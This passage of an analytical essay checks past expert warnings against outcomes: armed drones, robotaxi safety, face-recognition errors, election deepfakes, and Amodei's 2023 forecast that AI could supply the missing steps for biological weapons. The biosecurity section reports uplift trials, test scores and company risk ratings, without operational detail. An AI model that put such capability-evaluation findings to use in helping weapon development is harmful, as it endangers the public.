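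In Wood's account, a human still judges proportionality, because the commander weighs the attack before launching the weapon. This works well when the weapon strikes within minutes, but less well when a drone circles for hours, because a school bus may drive into the area after the commander has decided. Sharkey had raised this difficulty in the paper on the 2014 meetings, arguing that a military target can become a place full of civilians and that a robot wouldn't reassess it reliably enough.

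The legal argument also depends on the missing error rates. To compare the drone with the bomb, a commander must know roughly how many civilians each would kill, and Wood's conclusion applies to weapons that are reliable enough to allow that estimate. Wood stipulates that the drone in the example kills three to five civilians, but a real commander would need to get that number from tests in conditions like those of the planned attack.

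## How did warnings about driverless cars, face recognition and fake video turn out?

Armies publish almost nothing about how often their weapons pick the wrong target, but better records exist for civilian systems. In the United States, companies must report robotaxi crashes to the government, and a federal laboratory measures the errors of face recognition programs. Researchers can also count the fake videos from an election. Experts asked for rules in all three fields when the technology was new, and enough time has passed to check several of their warnings.

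### Cummings and the Senate, 2016

Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directed a robotics laboratory at Duke University, testified at a US Senate commerce committee hearing on self-driving cars on 15 March 2016. In her written testimony, *Hands Off* (2016), she supported research on the cars but called them "absolutely not ready for widespread deployment". She said they had trouble with standing water, drizzle, downpours and snow, and couldn't follow a police officer's gestures. People could also mislead them by faking GPS signals, or by using a $60 laser to make them detect objects that weren't there.

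Cummings wanted NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, to lead a programme of tests in extreme conditions. She opposed certifying any car until its maker disclosed how it was testing, and she agreed with California's decision to require a human in the driver's seat.

This argument was that the cars weren't capable enough, which was accurate in 2016. At the same hearing, Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project, gave figures that support it. In *Testimony of Dr. Chris Urmson* (2016), he reported 1.4 million miles in autonomous mode and 17 minor crashes, with test drivers still aboard all 56 vehicles. He asked Congress to let the transport secretary approve new designs, but he didn't say when the cars would be ready.

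Cummings gave no date either. She came closest to a forecast when she said the cars wouldn't be ready until companies replaced "superficial demonstrations" with rigorous tests. In a 2014 article attached to her testimony, she and Jason Ryan wrote that cars would need no driver "in the distant future". Six years later Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix. Most readers would have taken "distant" to mean more than six years, but the phrase is too vague to score.

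### What the developers promised

Company executives were much more willing to name a year. In August 2016 Ford's chief executive promised a ride-hailing car with no steering wheel or pedals by 2021 (Durbin, *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*, 2016). Ford missed the date, and in 2022 it stopped funding Argo AI, the company that was building its driving system. In September 2016 a co-founder of Lyft wrote that autonomous cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years (Pushing Pixels, *Hindsight 2021*, 2021), but they provided almost none.

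Elon Musk said in 2019 that driverless Tesla taxis would be on the road the following year, and he repeated the promise in 2020, according to Fortune (2025). Tesla started a small trial in Austin in June 2025.

Urmson, who had left Google to found the self-driving company Aurora, did better. In June 2019 he predicted small-scale deployment within five years, meaning a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles. He also thought the cars would take 30 to 50 years to be everywhere, according to an interview quoted in Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?* By mid-2024 Waymo was running several hundred robotaxis, so his first prediction was right. He had as strong a commercial interest as the others, so his accuracy is a reason not to dismiss every forecast from a company founder.

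### Cummings outside the hearing room

Cummings went further in interviews than she had in the Senate. Asked about the near term in June 2020, she said there would be no "tremendous leap in AI", only incremental advances in narrow areas, according to IHRIM's *Interview with Missy (Mary) Cummings* (2020). OpenAI had recently described GPT-3, the language model that led to ChatGPT. She also called for more regulation of safety-critical systems, though not of AI as a whole.

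A year later, in Earwolf's *Why Self-Driving Cars Aren't Coming Any Time Soon with Dr. Missy Cummings* (2021), she said self-driving might come in the next couple of years, but only in "smaller markets and in limited applications". The forecast fit 2023 well, when Waymo served the public in parts of three metropolitan areas.

By September 2021 she sounded more pessimistic. Conversable Economist (2021) quotes her as expecting "maybe some very limited geo-fenced operations for robo-taxis" (confined to a mapped area), with far less reach than Cruise and Waymo expected. She thought the cars couldn't reason under uncertainty, such as in bad weather or when people behaved oddly. She wished for a car that would spare her 14-year-old daughter from ever driving, but said "it's not going to happen".

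Waymo's taxis are still geo-fenced but no longer very limited. In September 2026, the service reached 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026) and completed about 1.53 million driverless rides in California alone, according to the state regulator's figures (Hubbard, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026). In October, the company was adding nearly 250 square miles to its service areas (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

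| Forecast | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cummings, 2016: not ready for wide deployment | Right, but a description of the present |
| Ford, 2016: no steering wheel by 2021 | Too early |
| Lyft co-founder, 2016: most rides within five years | Too early |
| Musk, 2019: robotaxis the next year | Too early, by about five years |
| Urmson, 2019: small-scale deployment within five years | Right |
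| Cummings, June 2021: only limited uses in the next couple of years | Right |
| Cummings, September 2021: at most very limited robotaxis | Too late |
| Cummings, September 2021: no car that drives itself everywhere | Still open |

Her 2016 claim, the only one she made in an advocacy setting, was her most cautious. This record gives little reason to think that asking for regulation made her exaggerate.

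### Are the taxis safe enough?

The Senate hearing was mainly about safety, and a car that can drive itself may still be unsafe. Cummings cited an estimate by the research organisation RAND that self-driving cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show they were as safe as human drivers. The estimate follows from the US rate at the time of about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have about three deaths on average in 275 million miles, and its chance of having none would be *e*⁻³, or about 5%.

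Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, so it has almost covered the distance. It hasn't met the condition, because people have died in crashes involving its cars. In San Francisco in January 2025, for instance, a person died when a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. That death is weak evidence of how well the software drives.

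Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so they allow a clearer comparison. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That implies about three such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. For crashes causing any injury, the reduction is 82%.

These are Waymo's figures about its own cars, though it takes the crashes from reports that federal rules require. The best outside check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from IIHS, a research institute that insurers fund. It used the reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to the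 company's own estimate. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data.

Cummings reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a study of California crashes from December 2021 to November 2023. She estimated that Waymo had about 1,000 crashes per 100 million miles, compared with 224 for average drivers and nearly 1,400 for people driving for services like Uber. She told Land Line that Waymo was at best as safe as those rideshare drivers, whom she considered four to six times more dangerous than the average driver (*Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests*, 2025).

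Much of this disagreement probably comes from what counts as a crash. Until 2025, companies had to report minor incidents, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. IIHS judged only 22% of the reported crashes on public roads serious enough that a person would report them to the police. If the same share applied to the crashes in Cummings's study, Waymo's rate would fall from 1,000 to about 220, almost exactly her figure for average drivers.

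The two studies also compare driverless cars with different groups of human drivers. The IIHS results imply that human drivers in the four cities have about 400 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles, well above Cummings's figure of 224 for non-interstate roads. Comparing a city taxi with people who drive in the same city seems fairer, so the IIHS result deserves more weight. But it applies only to Waymo, because no other company discloses its driverless mileage.

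Cummings was right about some of the dangers, even though Waymo's overall record is good. In October 2023 a driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian under a robotaxi run by Cruise, one of the two companies Cummings had named in 2021. The robotaxi dragged the pedestrian 20 feet to the kerb. General Motors closed Cruise the following year, as Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) recounts.

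Standing water, the first hazard on Cummings's 2016 list, was still a problem for driverless cars ten years later. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. Waymo recalled the software in 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). As an interim remedy, it kept the cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely, which is roughly the kind of limited operation Cummings had predicted.

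Cummings has since objected, in an interview for the Center for Auto Safety's *Missy Cummings*, that the cars "are not autonomous" because remote staff help them interpret what they see. Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology* reports that about 70 people were overseeing 3,000 Waymo vehicles at any time in early 2026. One person can't steer 43 cars, so the software is doing the driving. The verdict on her forecast would be different if the test were "no human help at all" rather than "no human in the car", but her Senate testimony was about people leaving the driver's seat.

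### Face recognition: measurements and forecasts

The best-known evidence against face recognition is a test of existing programs, not a forecast. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

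Campaigners cited these figures when they asked governments to stop police from using face recognition. But police use face recognition for identification, a different task in which a program compares a face with a database and lists the people who look most similar. A program that is poor at guessing gender might be good at identification, or the reverse. The study gave lawmakers a good reason to ask for tests of police systems, but it didn't measure those systems' error rates.

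The figures also went out of date quickly. Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test about a year later and found that Microsoft had cut its error rate for darker-skinned women from 20.8% to 1.5%. Amazon's program, which the original study hadn't covered, got about 31% of them wrong. IBM had also improved its program by 2020, so its original error rate of 34.7% was no longer current.

In 2019 NIST, the US standards institute, tested 189 face recognition programs. When the programs checked whether two photographs showed the same person, many produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for some demographic groups than for others. The rates were especially high for African and East Asian faces, but the most accurate programs had much smaller gaps between groups. Large differences can persist in systems that police use. In December 2025 Britain's Home Office released tests of a program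 for searching police photographs. At one setting, it returned false matches for 0.04% of white subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects.

When San Francisco's supervisors banned city agencies from using face recognition in May 2019, they predicted that the technology "will exacerbate racial injustice". They didn't say by when or by how much, so the prediction can't be scored, but later arrests are consistent with it. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he hadn't committed, after a program matched his licence photograph to a blurry image from a shop camera. By January 2025 *The Washington Post* had found at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after false matches, and most of the people arrested were Black.

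Nobody can calculate a rate from those eight cases, since police forces don't publish how many searches they run or how many lead to an arrest. The true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher, because innocent people often don't learn that face recognition software picked them out.

A more accurate program doesn't necessarily prevent such arrests. If the culprit isn't in the database, a program that always lists the closest faces will list only innocent people. A better program may even find closer lookalikes, whom a witness is more likely to pick out by mistake. Police can prevent these arrests by checking alibis first. The campaigners were right about a harm that depends on both error rates and how carefully detectives work.

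### Three thresholds for fake video

People who warn about deepfakes, meaning realistic fake video or audio made with AI, often don't distinguish between three successive thresholds: convincing fakes exist, they become cheap and common, and one changes the result of an election.

Convincing fake videos existed by the 2018 US midterm elections. In April 2018, BuzzFeed published one in which Barack Obama appeared to insult Donald Trump. Making it required a skilled impressionist (the comedian Jordan Peele) and more than 50 hours of computer processing.

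In the same year, according to *IEEE Spectrum*, a group of researchers made an unusually precise bet on whether a deepfake of a political candidate would get more than two million views by the end of 2018 before anyone debunked it. None did, so those who bet that one would were too early.

Most warnings from that period are harder to score. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron argued that a fake could swing an election if it appeared too late for the victim to rebut it. They said only that this could happen, so the claim can't be scored as right or wrong, even if it was a sensible warning. In 2019, as the 2020 election approached, Citron and other experts testified to a House committee about deepfakes. The most notorious political fake of that campaign season was a clip of Nancy Pelosi that somebody had slowed down, without using AI, to make her sound drunk.

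By July 2023, when a Senate subcommittee heard from three AI experts, language models had made text easy to fake as well. Bengio called disinformation a growing risk and said it was becoming hard to tell a machine from a person (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, listed misinformation among the risks people already faced, before turning to biological weapons. Senator Amy Klobuchar worried about election advertisements showing people who weren't real.

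Russell made the most specific claim. He told the senators that a system could read everything a person had posted online and write a disinformation campaign for that person, then do the same for a million people before lunch. He said this would have a far greater effect than broadcasting the same falsehood to everyone.

Russell was right about the capability. Models could already write tailored messages, and the cost of fakes was falling fast. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call that used a fake of Joe Biden's voice to tell them not to vote in the primary. The man who made the recording told NBC News that it took less than 20 minutes and cost a dollar. Biden still won the primary as a write-in candidate.

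His claim about the effect of tailoring has less support. In a study published in 2024, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts showed 8,587 people political messages written by GPT-4. The messages were persuasive, but tailoring them to the reader did not make them measurably more so. Hackenburg and colleagues later ran an experiment with nearly 77,000 people in Britain and also found that tailoring added little. But in a debate experiment with 900 people, Francesco Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 was more persuasive when it was given its opponent's age, politics and other details. Tailoring may matter more in an argument than in a single message, but the evidence doesn't support "far greater".

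### What people saw in 2024 and since

Deepfakes were easy to find in the 2024 elections, but they made up a small part of the false information. The Alan Turing Institute identified 16 viral cases in the British general election and 11 in the French and European elections combined. It found no evidence that AI-generated disinformation had measurably changed the result in the United States. Meta said AI content was less than 1% of the election misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms. However, the company had an interest in reporting a low number, and fact-checkers see only some of what circulates.

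Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes from 2024 elections around the world. Half weren't meant to deceive. Some campaigns, for example, used AI to translate a candidate's speech. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI, as the Pelosi clip had shown.

The deepfake most likely to have changed an election is a recording that spread in Slovakia two days before the September 2023 vote. In it, the liberal leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the election. His party lost after leading in some polls. But the polls were close and several other things happened in the last days of the campaign, so nobody can say how many votes the recording changed.

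Ireland's presidential election in October 2025 was a cleaner test of the last-minute fake that Chesney and Citron had feared. Days before the election, a video imitating a television news bulletin showed the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. She won with about 63% of the vote. Because the race was so lopsided, her win doesn't prove that a similar fake would fail in a close election.

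Meanwhile, deepfakes were seriously harming other people. In 2019 the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were pornographic, almost all of them showing women who hadn't consented. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call with fake colleagues. The experts who warned about elections were right that the technology would be dangerous, but legislators who listened only to them would have wrongly put protecting elections ahead of protecting these victims.

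### Forecasting a capability and forecasting its effect

| Warning | Capability | Timing | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars aren't ready | Right in 2016, too pessimistic by 2026 | Usually no date | Happened at Cruise, but Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers |
| Face recognition makes biased errors | Right, though the best programs improved | No date | Wrongful arrests happened, at an unknown rate |
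| Fake video will disrupt elections | Right | Too early for the 2018 bet, otherwise seldom dated | No confirmed change to a result, but serious harm elsewhere |

The advocates were most accurate about what machines could do. Their timing is mostly untested because they rarely gave dates. Car executives gave many dates and missed most of them. The warnings that failed most clearly were about harm, especially the expectation that fake videos would decide elections. These are three famous cases, so they can't show how often such forecasts fail in general.

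Forecasts of harm are likely to be less accurate than forecasts of capability because harm depends on more steps. For a deepfake to change an election, somebody has to make it, enough voters have to see it, they have to believe it, it has to change how they vote, and the race has to be close enough for those votes to matter. If each of these five steps had a 70% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the deepfake would have about a 17% chance of changing the election. Repeated attempts raise the odds that one will succeed, but an expert who is confident that somebody will make a deepfake can easily sound just as confident that it will change an election.

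The later steps also call for different expertise. Russell knows a great deal about what a language model can write, but political scientists know more than he does about what changes votes. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on campaign contact in US general elections, such as leaflets, phone calls and visits. Their best estimate was that this contact had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose. A senator who knew of that result in 2023 could have accepted everything Russell said about the technology and still doubted that a million tailored messages would change many votes.

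## Was the 2023 warning about biological weapons right?

On 25 July 2023, at the Senate hearing where Russell warned about tailored disinformation, Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned about biological weapons and said when to expect the danger. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) explains that some steps in using biology to cause harm require specialised knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could supply that knowledge, and they found that the models of 2023 could fill in some of the steps, but "incompletely and unreliably".

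Amodei wrote that extrapolating to the systems he expected in two to three years "suggests a substantial risk" that AI could "fill in all the missing pieces" if "appropriate guardrails and mitigations" were not in place. He said this could greatly widen the range of people technically able to carry out a large-scale attack.

Amodei asked the government to secure the AI supply chain, from the machines that make chips to the trained models on companies' servers. He wanted to require new models to pass safety tests before release, with biology among the top priorities. He also asked for funding for the science of measuring what models can do, which he said was in its infancy.

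Anthropic had a stake in these rules, which could have cost it money or hurt its rivals more than Anthropic. Amodei acknowledged that strict standards might slow AI development substantially, but Anthropic already tested its models for biological misuse.

### Period, threshold, hedge and condition

Two to three years from the hearing means July 2025 to July 2026, so the period is over.

The threshold is less clear, because "fill in all the missing pieces" could mean that a model can supply all the specialist knowledge, or that a person using the model can actually do the work. Amodei's next sentence, about who could carry out an attack, suggests the second meaning. So does his request, because the case for blocking a model's release is strongest if the model would enable people to do the work. But he didn't say that those people would be complete novices. A model that enabled only biology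 graduates would also widen the range of people who could carry out an attack.

"Substantial risk" does not specify a probability. If models failed to reach the threshold in time, an expert who meant 10% would have a Brier score of 0.01 and one who meant 60% would have 0.36, so the same words could express an excellent forecast or a poor one.

Companies added safeguards, so Amodei's condition wasn't met and nobody can check his claim about harm. Researchers can still check his claim about capability by testing models with their safeguards switched off. Amodei left out the condition when he spoke, according to Hendrix's transcript, and the subcommittee's chairman had already shortened the period to two years.

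Amodei called his forecast a "straightforward extrapolation" and gave the growth rates behind it. He estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two to five times a year, that chips doubled in speed every one to two years, and that algorithms doubled in efficiency every year. Multiplied together, these rates imply that the effective computing power used in training grows roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or 32 to 8,000 times over two to three years.

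But he published nothing that linked this growth to the number of biological steps a model could fill in. He described Anthropic's study only in broad terms and offered senators a private briefing. That was a sensible way to handle dangerous information, but outsiders could not check the most important part of the extrapolation.

### Anthropic and OpenAI raise their safeguards

In May 2025, two months before the period began, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its previous model hadn't needed them. The protections included programs that monitor conversations and block a narrow class of dangerous answers, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model.

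This was a precaution, as Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether Claude Opus 4 needed the protections. It later said it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific or technical backgrounds who tried to make such weapons.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one of Anthropic's tests, a planning exercise. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while another group also had Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People who used Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as the control group.

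Anthropic had decided that a five-fold increase would indicate significant extra risk. But the research group Epoch AI pointed out that the control group scored 25%, so a five-fold increase would have required a score of 125%. A good plan is also weak evidence that its author could carry it out. Still, Anthropic did more than the six other developers the Future of Life Institute examined, since the institute listed no such trial for any of them.

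OpenAI took a similar step on 17 July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology. By OpenAI's definition, a model at this level could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. The company wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this and was being cautious.

OpenAI's own test results were mixed. The model beat the average human score of 40% on 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong. On 108 questions about correcting faulty laboratory instructions, it scored below the median of 42% for scientists with doctorates. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version that had no safeguards. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, but that inexperienced users would still need practical skills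 and judgement. Some of the model's mistakes could have set a partly trained person back by months.

OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same rating, again without definitive evidence. In December 2025 it described a newer model, GPT-5.2, as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe harm, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*

These decisions show that by mid-2025 two leading companies could not rule out that their models had reached a dangerous level, not that the models had reached it. They reasonably support Amodei's forecast, which was only of a "substantial risk". OpenAI's decision is more useful evidence because Anthropic was in effect assessing its own chief executive's forecast.

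### Experts who expected to wait until 2030

Amodei expected faster progress than most specialists did. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate forecasts. The researchers asked when AI would pass various tests and how much each result would raise the risk of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people.

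One threshold was for an AI model to match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* that OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, months after the survey. The model scored 43.8%, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialities.

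Most of these forecasts were therefore too late by about five years or more. The experts' median estimate of the risk of such an epidemic rose from 0.3% to 1.5% a year if AI could match the top team.

Williams and colleagues also asked about a more practical achievement, in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The experts' median estimate of the risk was then 1.25%. It fell back to 0.4% if companies made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Like Amodei, these experts thought the danger depended heavily on safeguards, but some of the safeguards they considered had nothing to do with AI models.

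This is good evidence that Amodei was right to expect rapid progress. It is weaker evidence that AI could fill in every missing piece, because a model can answer questions about an experiment without enabling anyone to do it.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

The best public test of practical help took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off.

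Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, and nobody taught them the techniques. They attempted five tasks that model parts of building a virus. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group they came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 people with only the internet (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

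Hong and colleagues found some signs of a smaller benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step. In an analysis added later, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range of uncertainty ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

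The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. Hong and colleagues designed it expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

But the low success rate matters more for Amodei's claim than the comparison between the groups does. If AI had been filling in all the missing pieces for novices, far more than four of 77 should have finished. Allowing for chance, the true rate for similar people in the same conditions was probably below about 13%, which is strong evidence that mid-2025 models didn't enable most novices to do the work within eight weeks.

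The trial gave participants a laboratory and materials and didn't require them to join the separate tasks into one project, which made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. But they couldn't ask another person for help, study at home or continue after eight weeks, which made it harder. A determined attacker might persist for much longer. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. Their funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI companies set up. The Forum had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the trial's design.

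The trial also ended only a month after Amodei's period began. Participants received GPT-5 on day 28 of the study and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. No one appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models, so the practical evidence covers only the beginning of his period.

### Forecasters expected more from the trial

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict what share of each group would complete the core tasks. All 77 made their predictions before anyone knew the results.

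| Forecasters | Internet only (median) | Internet and AI (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The experts who had forecast test scores underestimated how capable AI would be, while these forecasters overestimated how helpful it would be. Adjusting both sets of forecasts in the same direction would therefore have made one of them worse.

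Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, even though they knew the most about the work. They may have forgotten how hard the basics are for a beginner, but Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small and the differences between them noisy.

After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected 7% of the people using AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If 25% succeeded, compared with 5% of the people using only the internet, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7%.

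### Why tests, trials and company ratings disagree

A test like the one o3 passed measures what a model knows when an expert has written the question. In a laboratory, a novice has to work out what to ask, notice wrong answers, and carry out the procedure by hand. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without it, but asked for the correct materials at about the same rate. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because it is easier to copy a technique after seeing it.

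Some of the difficulty may have come from how people used the models. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture, and a model can't assess the health of cells without one. But people who used the models more didn't do noticeably better in the cell-growing task, so more practice with chatbots might not have helped much.

The tests still measure something important. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, the organisation behind the virology test, told Transformer he was shocked that a model could do so well on questions about hands-on knowledge. He suggested that people may call such knowledge "tacit" partly because they need years of experience to hold all the scattered facts in mind, whereas a model doesn't. If so, models may already have much of the knowledge that specialists thought only practice could teach, and a partly trained person could benefit from it more than a novice.

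Companies use ratings for a different purpose, which is to decide whether to add safeguards. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its model could help someone build a weapon. Unnecessary safeguards would annoy some legitimate researchers, but leaving out necessary ones could contribute to a catastrophe, so the company should probably add them. The default in a randomised trial is nearly the opposite, because researchers don't report an effect unless chance is unlikely to explain it. A model can therefore get a "High" rating from its maker and show no significant effect in a trial, and both results can be correct.

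Sceptics had reason to ask for better evidence. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a research review published about midway through the period of Amodei's forecast, found that existing studies were at an early stage and often speculative or limited in their methods.

### Company ratings in 2026

By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

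In mid-2026, in the last months of Amodei's period, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, which put it above the lower threshold. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It also treated Claude Opus 5, released at about the end of the period, as having CB-1 capabilities.

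Later models received similar ratings. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, it treated that model as CB-1 too, saying that the model's weaknesses limited its ability to replace scarce experts. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the CB-2 threshold either. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capabilities.

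The wording has changed since 2025, when Anthropic could say only that it couldn't rule the danger out. But these are still a company's judgements about its own products. Transformer reported that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier 2026 model, the company said it was "not sure" how gains on its tests translated into real-world help. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and concluded that the CB-2 judgement rested mostly on exercises in which people tried to get dangerous help from the model and found its strategic judgement, ideas and technical guidance lacking.

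Anthropic also changed the higher threshold during 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording covered helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new wording requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic called this a clarification, although its *Risk Report* (2026) lists it as an "updated threshold". The new wording looks harder to meet, so a finding that a model is below the threshold may not mean the same thing in late 2026 as it would have at the start of the year.

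Amodei's threshold, that a model can "fill in all the missing pieces", differs from both of these. It is more demanding than CB-1, because a model can give meaningful help and still leave some pieces missing, but it doesn't require the model to help invent a new weapon.

### A verdict for each reading

| Reading of the threshold | Mid-2025 models | 2026 models |
|---|---|---|
| Answers hard virology questions as well as top specialists | Yes, on one prominent test | Yes |
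| Meaningfully helps someone with a basic technical background | The companies couldn't rule it out | Yes, in Anthropic's judgement |
| Enables most novices to complete core laboratory tasks | No | No published trial |
| Fills in every missing piece for a large-scale attack | No public evidence that it does | No public evidence that it does |

Amodei was right about the direction and speed of progress, and his warning of a "substantial risk" was reasonable given what the companies found two years later. If a senator took him to mean that almost anyone with a chatbot would be able to make a biological weapon by 2025, that prediction was too early. Nobody has published a trial that could settle whether the practical claim was true by mid-2026. Researchers could still run one on the models from that time, if the companies have kept them.

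### Why the absence of an attack settles little

Transformer reported in early 2026 that there had been no AI-enabled biological attack on the scale Amodei feared. His claim was about what people would have the technical ability to do, so the absence of an attack doesn't refute it. An attacker also needs a motive, money, materials and a way to avoid getting caught. Most people who could do serious harm with biology evidently don't want to. The United States awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences each year, yet its deadliest modern biological attack, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people.

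Safeguards may also have stopped some people. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). Gounder counts five cases in *Anthropic report* (2026). These cases are evidence that people with scientific training sought risky help from a model, but not that any of them was building a weapon or that the model's help would have been enough to build one.

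Given the experts' own estimates, a year without a major human-caused epidemic is weak evidence about whether AI has raised the risk. Such a year is 98.5% likely if AI has raised the yearly risk to 1.5%, and 99.7% likely if the risk is still 0.3%. Even ten such years in a row would be weak evidence, since they would be 86% likely at the higher risk and 97% likely at the lower one.

The rarity of attacks also makes it hard to know how much AI could add to the danger. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. With so few cases, she said, it is hard to tell whether people have been held back by a lack of knowledge or by something else that a better chatbot wouldn't change.

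## How have forecasts of human-level AI given to governments and the public fared?

Amodei's biological warning was about one dangerous skill, but other experts have told governments and the public when machines might match people at nearly everything. They call such machines human-level AI, artificial general intelligence (AGI) or, in Anthropic's case, "powerful AI", and use "superintelligence" for machines far better than people. These terms overlap but are defined differently, and several of the forecasts came with no definition.

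### Five warnings, 2014 to 2024

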